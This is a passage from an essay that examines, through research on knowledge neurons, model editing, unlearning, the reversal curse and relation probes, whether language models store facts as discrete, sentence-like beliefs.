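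Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their evidence from ROME supports a narrower conclusion, that the *edit* inserted something tied to particular words. If the edit overrides the original fact, the model may still use the original when the wording doesn't trigger the new one. The answer "dentist" for "tooth pain" might then show that the original association covers more wordings than its replacement, which would make the original more like a belief.

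### Several sets of neurons for one fact

A model may also store a fact in more than one place. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports pairs of neuron sets in which suppressing both sets at once makes a model lose the answer, a pattern it calls degeneracy. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, looked for larger groups of knowledge neurons that could each support a fact without the others. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by about 9% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by about 56%.

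This pattern depends heavily on how the neurons are grouped. When Chen and colleagues used a standard clustering method instead, suppressing some groups lowered the probability almost as much as suppressing all of them (34% versus 39%), so there was little sign of backup stores. Their preferred method also kept only groups that could produce the answer on their own. The experiment therefore shows that a model can contain several groups that are each sufficient for a fact, but not that the model's neurons are naturally divided that way.

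Such groups of neurons would raise the same problem as Clouseau's two beliefs, except that both groups would support the same fact.

The neurons for a fact can also change with the wording of the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located knowledge neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact, then calculated the share of them that recurred in at least two phrasings:

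$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two phrasings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if this share was below a threshold. By this standard, three methods of locating neurons all classified 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the share averaged about 3%.

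The percentages would change with the threshold, and some of the disagreement between phrasings must come from errors in locating the neurons. But Dai and colleagues' original procedure discarded neurons that did not recur in most phrasings, so it could not have revealed how many such neurons there were. If the model uses different neurons for "The capital of China is" and "China's capital is", it may have no single item that answers both, or it may have one item that different neurons help to retrieve.

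### What tracing can still show

Defenders of causal tracing can accept most of this. A trace identifies where information needed for an answer passes during processing, not every place that stores the fact. Hase and colleagues say that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that their results do not make the traces wrong. Tracing did reveal that the MLP layers are important at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others.

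This reply is right, but accepting it means giving up the inference from "the answer depends on this layer" to "this layer stores the fact". To defend that inference, an experimenter needs a test that an edit would usually fail if it were made in the wrong place.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish the layers that look up a subject's properties from the components that later extract the answer. To find the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the hidden states, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. For facts from CounterFact, they first found the components that directly raised the answer's score, then the MLP layers that contributed most through those components. They changed facts by training only the lookup layers, and compared the results with training the whole model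 and with training an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random.

One test used a multiple-choice question instead of the original prompt. In another, the edited model was retrained on half of the facts it was supposed to have lost, to see whether the other half came back. Across Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, edits to the lookup layers withstood these tests best. Edits placed by causal tracing and similar methods were often no better than training the whole model.

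Location therefore seems to matter for whether an edit lasts. A lasting edit is better evidence than a changed answer that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because it is harder to achieve in the wrong place. But the location that Guo and colleagues found belongs to a process used for many facts, and it doesn't separate one athlete's sport from another's.

### Does a discrete belief need a place?

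A second reply draws on Egan's point that a discrete belief does not need its own location. If Egan is right, the near-zero correlation between tracing and editing is irrelevant to propositional modularity. The relevant test would be the word-processor one, whether any single fact can be removed without changing the others.

This is a good reply, but only if facts can pass that test. Chen and colleagues ran a version of it by setting the weights of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero. They either used the neurons for one phrasing or combined those for all phrasings. These are the results for LLaMA3-8b, where higher scores are better and a rise in perplexity means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text:

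| Type of fact | Neurons removed | Erased for that phrasing | Erased for other phrasings | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | All phrasings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, the model could still answer nearly all the other phrasings after losing the neurons for one. Removing the neurons for every phrasing erased the fact more effectively, but it damaged unrelated facts and doubled the model's perplexity. Even then, the erasure score for other phrasings was only 0.40.

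These facts fail the test as Chen and colleagues ran it, but setting a neuron to zero also removes whatever else it helps to store. A more precise change, spread across many weights, might remove one fact and preserve the rest. The failure is therefore good evidence that facts do not have their own neurons, but weaker evidence that no edit could separate them.

Research on unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model, tries to find such changes, with discouraging results so far. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test whether changing the parameters identified as holding some knowledge is an effective way to remove it, and found that it is not. A difficulty with all such tests is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact.

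Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got around this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, such as email addresses and birth cities, for 1,200 fictional people divided into six groups. They assigned each group its own 5% of the trainable weights, picked individually and at random from almost the whole network. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight.

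They then used existing methods to try to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three. To measure precision, they estimated how often a randomly chosen weight from the target set showed more sign of the intended change than one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When the targets were email addresses in the smaller model, none of the existing methods, including AlphaEdit, scored above 0.515. Yet a method called SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost completely on the usual tests.

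For comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true locations. It scored 0.915 and removed the addresses while largely preserving the other details. They then briefly retrained each model on a separate set of personal details to test whether the erased addresses would return. Many returned after AlphaEdit, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after the method given the locations. But SimNPO held up as well as that method for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

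The experiment illustrates Egan's argument. Each group's weights were scattered through the network, so its details had no location in the ordinary sense, yet a method that targeted those weights could remove the details fairly cleanly. But the researchers removed whole groups rather than single facts. They also always removed one type of detail and kept another, because some methods struggled when the two sets were alike. Removing one person's email address while keeping everyone else's would be a harder test, and closer to the one that facts must pass to count as discrete beliefs.

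Ordinary training does not assign facts to weights in advance, and how it stores them depends partly on the data. Iofinova and Alistarh found no sign that their small model stored facts in different layers according to relation, even though the objects for the six relations were independent of one another. They then trained another model in which the object for the first relation always determined the object for the second, so the model could have stored each such pair of facts as a single item. When ROME changed the first fact in a pair, the second changed with it about 90% of the time, which suggests that the two were largely stored together. But when the researchers trained all the weights to make the model forget the first relation altogether, the second remained almost intact. Whether the pair looked like one item or two therefore depended on the editing method.

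## Is the stored association structured like a sentence?

The sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle" has parts for the tower, the city and the relation between them. Someone who believes it can usually name the city when asked about the tower, and the tower when asked for a landmark in Seattle. A ROME edit changes the association in only one direction, which Meng and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. In their example, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

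This follows from how ROME works, because a prompt that mentions only Seattle does not produce the key for the Space Needle. The key-value pair also has just two parts, one for the subject and one for the relation and object together, roughly "is in Paris". Neither part represents "is in" alone, so there is no relation part that a fact about another building could reuse.

These are features of the edit, however, and a fact learned in training could be stored in another form.

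### The reversal curse

In 2023, experiments on ordinary training found the same one-way pattern. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have met them before. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others the description always came first. A further group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. They then trained GPT-3 on these sentences and asked it new questions:

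| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name had come before the description in training but the question gave the description first, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the same set. The test therefore found no link, even a weak one, from the description to the name.

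Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a parent correctly for 79% of the questions, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

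A model that fails to reverse a sentence has not always made a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not determine how to complete "The building in Seattle is", because Seattle has many buildings. This objection does not apply to the experiment with GPT-3, because each invented description fitted exactly one person.

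### Why one direction does not bring the other

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyze the problem in a one-layer transformer that receives a person $s$ and a relation $r$. In the simplest case, the score for an answer $y$ is:

$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(W_{y,s} + W_{y,r})$$

Here $W_{y,s}$ is the support for the answer from the person, and $W_{y,r}$ is the support from the relation. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises $W_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$. But answering "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on $W_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$, a different entry in the matrix. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on husbands alone leaves the right wife with the same score as every other wife.

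They also prove that the model can learn the reverse direction if the training data includes statements that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". A simplified case with two people shows why. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob:

$$\text{husbands only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with identity statements: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

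The unknown $x$ is the link from Bob to Alice. In this model, gradient descent favors the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when the rows are similar. On the left the norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so the model learns no reverse link. On the right the norm is smallest when $x = 1$, because the two rows are then identical, so the model learns the reverse link without any rule about husbands and wives.

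Ma and colleagues tested the method on a real language model with 1 billion parameters. They trained it on sentences about 100 invented couples, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", but none that directly stated who Bob's wife was. The model then correctly answered nearly 50% of reverse questions, such as who Bob's wife is, compared with none after training on husbands alone. To do this, it had to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as interchangeable to some extent, as a system with sentence-like structure could. But accuracy depended heavily on how the names were tokenized. It was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers and only 10% when they were three tokens long. If the model had one reusable representation of each person, the length of the name should matter much less.

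### Reversal in newer models

The gap has narrowed a good deal since GPT-4. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing words and having it complete the passage. GPT-5 could answer questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about nine points to two.

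In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because the options supply the missing name. A model with only a forward link, from band to club, could recall the Boardwalk club when given "Oasis" and match it to the question. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model lists some bands and checks each one. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered many more stored facts than unstored ones, but checking candidates would also require the fact to be stored.

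A model may also do well on reverse questions because its training text stated the facts in both orders. Some training methods add the reverse order deliberately. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reverse questions.

Other methods hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models trained this way to see whether they stored each fact once or twice. On reverse questions about invented celebrities, a version of BERT reached 86.4% accuracy and Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0%, while models with ordinary training scored close to zero. If training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero.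 The models therefore had to be trained to produce those names, and learning the forward direction did not teach them the reverse.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activity in the MLP layers just before the model answered a question and just before it answered the reverse. The two patterns were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that both models probably hold two entries, one for each direction. Some distance is to be expected, since the model is about to produce a different name each time. The classifier could also detect only linear patterns. Still, if both directions drew on one structured item, we would expect a closer link between them.

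### Words and concepts

If a stored association is structured like a sentence, its part for cheese should represent cheese whatever word the prompt uses. Informal tests of ROME on GPT-2 gave mixed results. One edit changed the model's answer about what cheese is made from, which had been milk, but not its answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese.

That looks like an edit to a word. But edits of this kind also made "milk" less probable for other cheeses, including cheddar, feta and gouda, though the edit to "cheese" did not change the preferred answer for them. If the edit had changed a concept, a change to cheese should carry over to cheddar, but a change to feta should not affect gouda. Instead, the effects seemed to spread in every direction, and their size depended on the prompt. Overlapping keys would produce this pattern, since "cheddar" and "cheese" probably have similar keys,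 so an edit to a kind of cheese can affect the whole category as easily as the reverse.

The result for "fromage" is weak evidence about whether facts carry over between languages. GPT-2's training text was almost entirely English, so the model may never have connected the French word with cheese. A fairer test would edit a fact in a multilingual model that already answers correctly in both languages. Even then, if the edit didn't carry over, it could have overridden the original fact in one language and left it intact in the other, as may have happened with "toothache" and "tooth pain".

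### One map for many subjects

The best evidence for reusable parts in stored facts comes from how models retrieve them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model goes from subject to object in the same way for every fact with the same relation. Their hypothesis was that a single formula could approximate all the layers in between:

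$$R(\mathbf{s}) = W_r\,\mathbf{s} + b_r$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $R(\mathbf{s})$ approximates the final state, which the model decodes into its answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ depend on the relation but not on the subject. Hernandez and colleagues estimated them by measuring how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ affected the final state and averaging over eight example facts. They then applied the formula to new subjects.

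They tried 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. A map for "plays the instrument" took Miles Davis to the trumpet and could do the same for musicians who had played no part in its construction. The maps also worked in reverse as a way to intervene. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues calculated the change to the subject's state that the map would turn into "guitar":

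$$\Delta \mathbf{s} = W_r^{-1}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ and $\mathbf{o}'$ are the final states for "trumpet" and "guitar". For the relations examined most closely, adding this change worked about as well as replacing the whole state with a guitarist's. The maps therefore capture something the model uses.

Different maps can also read different facts from one subject. From the hidden states for Bill Bradley, a senator who had played basketball, one map produced his sport and another produced his university. Such maps can recover facts that the model does not output. After prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the relevant map ranked it first 54% of the time.

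The model therefore reuses one state for a subject across many relations and one procedure for a relation across many subjects, but not for all facts. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

The maps are also less specific than the relations they are named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained maps for the same 47 relations and applied each map to the subjects of the other relations. Some scored above 70% on a relation they were not trained for. They found that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, so the maps for a capital's country and a food's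 country compute much the same thing. This helps explain why they could compress all 47 maps from about 788 million numbers to less than a million and still decode the facts well.

"Is the capital of" and "is a dish from" are different predicates, even when both lead to Italy. A linear map that extracts a country from either kind of subject does not represent that difference. It works more like a column heading in a table, under which the model can look up an entry for many kinds of subject. A table can organize information without containing sentences, so the linear maps support the idea that stored facts have some internal organization but do not show that they are structured like sentences.

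### Facts given in the prompt

Models show more sentence-like structure when the facts are in their input. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, gave a 13-billion-parameter model passages such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and read propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from its activations. Features for the two people and two jobs would not be enough to determine who has which job, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised with John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

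The model seems to solve it by adding a binding vector to each word's state:

$$Z_{\text{Greg}} = f_{\text{Greg}} + b_1, \qquad Z_{\text{nurse}} = f_{\text{nurse}} + b'_1$$

The vectors $f$ represent the words, and the binding vectors $b_1$ and $b'_1$ mark the two words as belonging together. Laura and "physicist" have a different matching pair of binding vectors. Feng and colleagues located the binding vectors in a space of about 50 dimensions out of 5,120. When they swapped this part of two people's states, the model answered questions as if the people had swapped attributes. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since the same parts in a different arrangement represent a different fact.

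To read whole propositions, they trained one simple classifier for each type of word (names, countries, occupations and foods), then matched each attribute to the name with the most similar binding vector. They trained the classifiers only on English sentences made from templates, and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations as well:

| Passages | Overlap with the true propositions | Passages with every proposition right |
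|---|---|---|
| English templates | 0.99 | 97% |
| English stories | 0.90 | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 26% |

An overlap of 1 means the two sets of propositions are identical. The score for Spanish suggests the states represent more than particular English words. When the prompt told the model to answer the opposite, the probes' overlap on the English templates was still 0.99, while the model's own answers scored 0.49.

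But the probes assign the relation "WorksAs" because "nurse" is an occupation, without detecting the relation itself. This works because the test passages contained only one relation for each type of attribute. Given a passage saying that Greg married a nurse, the same method might well output that he works as one. The binding measure was also too noisy to reliably distinguish the second person from the third in a passage about three people.

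Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, use the distance between a model's states for two entities to tell whether the entities are related, and the direction from one state to the other to tell how they are related. Their probe recovered relations from descriptions of family trees, metro maps and three other domains, and worked for relation types it had not been trained on. Changing the states in the space that the probe uses also shifted the model's answers. Accuracy fell as the structures grew larger.

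All these structures exist in activations while the model processes a passage, and neither kind of probe tested facts stored in the weights. The difference matters because Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt but fail to reverse one learned in training. A model could therefore build something like a sentence when it reads a fact but keep only one-way associations in its weights. The language of thought hypothesis requires sentence-like structure in stored beliefs that affect thinking, so finding such structure in activations is not enough to establish the hypothesis.

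### Separate without being sentence-like

If a model stores a fact in only one direction, that counts against sentence-like structure, but the fact could still be stored separately from others. A state can be discrete without having parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's node for "A and B" is. If a model stores the two directions of a fact as two entries, it divides its storage more finely than common sense divides beliefs.

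This creates a different problem for discrete beliefs. Egan's point about Henry was that some beliefs are gained and lost together, and "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle is where the Space Needle is" are about as close as two beliefs can be. An association that can change while its reverse stays the same seems like less than a whole belief. The belief might instead be both associations together, but only if something in the model keeps them in agreement. The reversal experiments found no sign of this in the weights, except where training had supplied the second direction or encouraged it.

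The linear maps also complicate separability. If one map serves hundreds of musicians, changing the weights behind it could alter the model's outputs about all of them, while changing Miles Davis's state affects only facts about him. An experimenter can therefore change one of those facts separately only by changing his state in a direction that doesn't affect the results of the maps for his other properties.

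## Do the facts that follow from an edited fact change with it?

An edit that changes one fact about a subject and no others can still be wrong, because some of the other facts should change too. For example, someone who comes to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris should also conclude that it is in France. Researchers say that an edit propagates when the facts that follow from the edited fact change to agree with it.

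Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give an example about the musician Prince, who founded Paisley Park Records. The edit gives Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Afterward, the model should answer some questions differently and others as before:

| Question | Right answer after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
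| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | Logical generalization |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Can now be Carminowe's profession | Composition with a fact about the new sibling |
| Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Can now be Carminowe | Composition with a fact about another subject |
| Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Can now be Carminowe | Aliases |
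| Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson | Preservation |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | Relation specificity |

The last two questions matter as much as the others, because a model that answered "Nicholas Carminowe" to every question about Prince would get some of the changed answers right without inferring anything.

### Vipers and vertebrates

In 2021, Hase and colleagues tested whether changing a model's belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it. They trained small models to label sentences true or false, using pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model correctly accepted the first sentence of a pair, it labelled the second correctly 85.6% of the time. When a model labelled the second sentence false, it should also have labelled the first false, but it did so only 16.5% of the time.

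Hase and colleagues then corrected the models' mistakes one at a time. Accuracy on the sentences that followed from a corrected one rose from 58% to between 72 and 76%, depending on the method. These scores are less impressive than they look because there were only two possible answers, so a model could get many right by luck. After ten corrections in a row, the best method reached only 61%.

Some of the right consequences may have changed only because so much else did, which is another reason to doubt that the models were drawing inferences. Hase and colleagues reversed the label of each of 8,642 sentences in turn and recorded which other labels changed. They found 9.7 million changes, or about 1,100 for each reversal, and could see no reason why one sentence affected another. If changing A altered B, and changing B altered C, then changing A altered C only 24% of the time. The updates came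 from ordinary further training, which can disturb a model widely, so the results are weak evidence about how separately the model had stored the facts.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built a much larger test, RippleEdits, from triples in Wikidata. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that falsify randomly chosen facts, and 1,000 that falsify facts about popular subjects. A false object always has the same type as the true one, such as another city in place of a capital city. For each of 54 relations, they wrote question templates and rules for working out which other facts depend on it. This gave them between 19 and 27 questions per edit on average.

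They counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly. They dropped any question that depended on facts the model could not recall before the edit. For example, a model that did not know Carminowe's profession would not be asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. An answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in the model's next 20 tokens.

These are the average scores for GPT-2 XL across the three sets of edits. MEND uses a second, trained network to calculate the change in weights.

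| What the questions test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

Aliases were the exception: every model and method scored at least 86.8% on them. An edit about Prince usually holds for "Prince Roger Nelson" too, which suggests that it is tied to more than one name. Some of the failures in logical generalization are unsurprising because ROME's edits work in only one direction, and naming Carminowe's sibling requires the reverse.

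The edits spread too little to the facts that should change, but more surprisingly, they also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. On relation specificity, ROME preserved only 38% of the tested facts about the edited subject, though it had kept most facts about *other* subjects intact in Meng and colleagues' tests. So editing the fact about Prince's sibling often damages what the model can say about his mother.

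Results also depended heavily on how popular the subject was. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. Larger models did better overall.

The researchers examined 200 failures for each of several models. After ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 20.5% of the wrong answers were the original ones. In another 45%, the model avoided answering, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and the rest were other mistakes. So not every failure is a case of the old belief surviving beside the new one. But the sample could include questions whose original answers were still correct after the edit. Among failures on questions whose answers should have changed, the old answer probably accounts for a larger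 share.

### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared these edits with a much simpler method, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence before the question to ask the model to imagine that the new fact is true. Averaged over the three sets, this prompt beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. For popular subjects in LLaMA, logical generalization was 22.0% with ROME and 57.2% with the prompt, while relation specificity was 20.6% with ROME and 78.0% with the prompt.

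In GPT-NeoX, however, the prompt did worse than ROME on one kind of composition for recent facts (29.0% against 54.3%). GPT-3, a much larger model, averaged between 78 and 90% on the three sets but scored only about a third on logical generalization in two of them, partly because it often declined to answer.

Still, LLaMA could work out many consequences of a new fact when the fact was in the prompt, so a general inability to reason doesn't explain why it missed them after an edit. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the word "imagine" in the prompt is an instruction to answer as if the fact were true, and an edit includes no such instruction.

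### Longer chains in MQuAKE

The consequences in RippleEdits are at most two steps from the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two, three or four facts. For example, Andrew Stanton created the film WALL-E, Stanton's employer is Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. One test changes the film's creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and moves the university's headquarters to Beijing. After both edits, a model asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters should answer "Beijing".

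Zhong and colleagues took the chains from Wikidata and kept only those whose original facts GPT-J could recall one by one. They also checked that it could recall any unedited facts in the new chain. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. Each test applied only the edits for one chain, with these results for GPT-J:

| | New facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Question about the whole chain | The same, with step-by-step reasoning |
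|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models could recall nearly all the facts they needed but seldom combined them. Even the unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5% of these questions correctly, though it could recall every fact in the chain, so the edited models should be compared with that score rather than with 100%. That baseline may overstate how well GPT-J combines facts, since its training text could have stated some of the original answers outright, which it could not do for answers that depend on an edit, such as the employer of WALL-E's new creator.

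Many of these edits are absurd, which might have made the questions harder. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a second set from real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled all the new facts but correctly answered only 0.3% of the questions about whole chains, compared with 34.3% before editing. So the absurdity of the edits cannot be the main reason for the failures.

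Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled ROME's score on the false changes and raised its score on the real ones to 11.3%. This kind of reasoning lets a model write down an intermediate answer and then use that answer as part of the prompt. The result again suggests that the models can use a new fact more easily when it appears in the text.

Zhong and colleagues built on this with MeLLo, which keeps the new facts in a list outside the model. The model divides each question into smaller ones, answers them, and checks each answer against the most relevant fact on the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts, close to its score before editing. When the list contained the edits for 3,000 chains at once, the figure dropped to 14.2%. MeLLo is a practical way to keep answers up to date, but because it doesn't store the new facts in the model's weights,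 it isn't evidence about how a model uses the facts stored there.

### Newer methods and borrowed consequences

Better editing methods have not solved the problem. Park and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which protects existing associations more strictly than ROME, on 100 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. It scored 100% on aliases but only 21% on logical generalization. On composition, it scored 48% with facts about the new object and 0% with facts about another subject. Their own method, SUIT, scored 26% on logical generalization and also 0% on composition with facts about another subject. They do not name the model used for this test, but their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B.

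The zero may be unreliable. MEMIT scored zero on the same questions, although it had reached 39% in GPT-2 XL. It also scored only 13% on aliases, where Cohen and colleagues had never found a score below 86.8%. With just 100 edits, these differences may be due to how the test was set up.

Methods that also insert the consequences score much higher. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches Wikidata for rules that usually hold, such as that a person's mother is their father's spouse, then uses a language model to select the ones that are generally true. Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. ChainEdit finds the rule about mothers and prompts the model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", ChainEdit inserts both that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary.

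With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the composition score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, and the success rate of the edits themselves fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues trace that drop to a weakness in how MEMIT handles several edits about one subject, and a modified version of MEMIT largely avoided the drop.

ChainEdit selects the rule, queries for the missing fact and writes the conclusion into the weights, so the model can answer without making an inference. The gain in logical generalization therefore does not show that the model has become better at working out consequences.

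Dong and colleagues also checked whether the models had failed because they lacked the facts connecting an edit to its consequences. Using the modified version of MEMIT, they limited the test to questions for which Llama 3 could supply those facts itself. Without ChainEdit, this raised logical generalization only from 19.3% to 19.5%, so the model usually failed to reach the conclusion even when it could supply the connecting facts.

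Putting the connecting fact in the prompt instead raised logical generalization to 33.1% and composition from 33.2% to 68.4%. The gain in composition is less impressive than it looks, because the connecting fact can contain the answer. If the question is about the profession of Prince's sibling, for example, the connecting fact is Carminowe's profession, which is also the answer.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, also insert related facts but choose all their new values together. For each edit, their method (JNO) lists neighboring facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It gives facts with similar keys similar new values, because one matrix can't easily produce very different outputs for similar keys. It also limits the change to any fact whose key resembles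 the key of a fact that should stay the same. If the planned values still seem unlikely to produce the right answers, JNO skips the edit. It made about 96% of the edits in Llama 3.

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, every method edited the neighboring facts too, including older methods such as ROME and MEMIT. The scores therefore cannot be compared directly with those for single edits. These results are all for popular subjects in Llama 3 8B:

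| Method | Facts inserted | Logical generalization |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT alone | The edited fact | 18.6% |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | The edited fact and its consequences | 58.7% |
| MEMIT in the 2026 comparison | The edited fact and its neighbors | 58.3% |
| JNO | The edited fact and its neighbors | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement since 2023 seems to come from inserting more facts. JNO's joint planning contributes less, about 14 points over MEMIT and nine over the next best method. The comparison between the two studies is inexact because Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let edits accumulate. Even when a method inserts consequences directly, the model still gets more than a quarter of the tested ones wrong.

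### A world with known probabilities

RippleEdits and MQuAKE mostly test consequences that are supposed to be certain, but many real consequences are only probable. For example, learning that someone studied architecture should raise your confidence that they are an architect. To test such cases, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, created an artificial world in which they could calculate how much each belief should change.

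The researchers took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and generated a training text of 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts. Some properties depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied, and their citizenship depends on where they were born. The researchers deliberately made the text noisy, so different sentences might give different occupations for the same person. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on this text, and it learned over 90% of the facts.

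Their standard is an ideal reasoner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. It estimates each probability by counting sentences in the training text. To find a person's probable occupation, it averages over the places where they might have studied:

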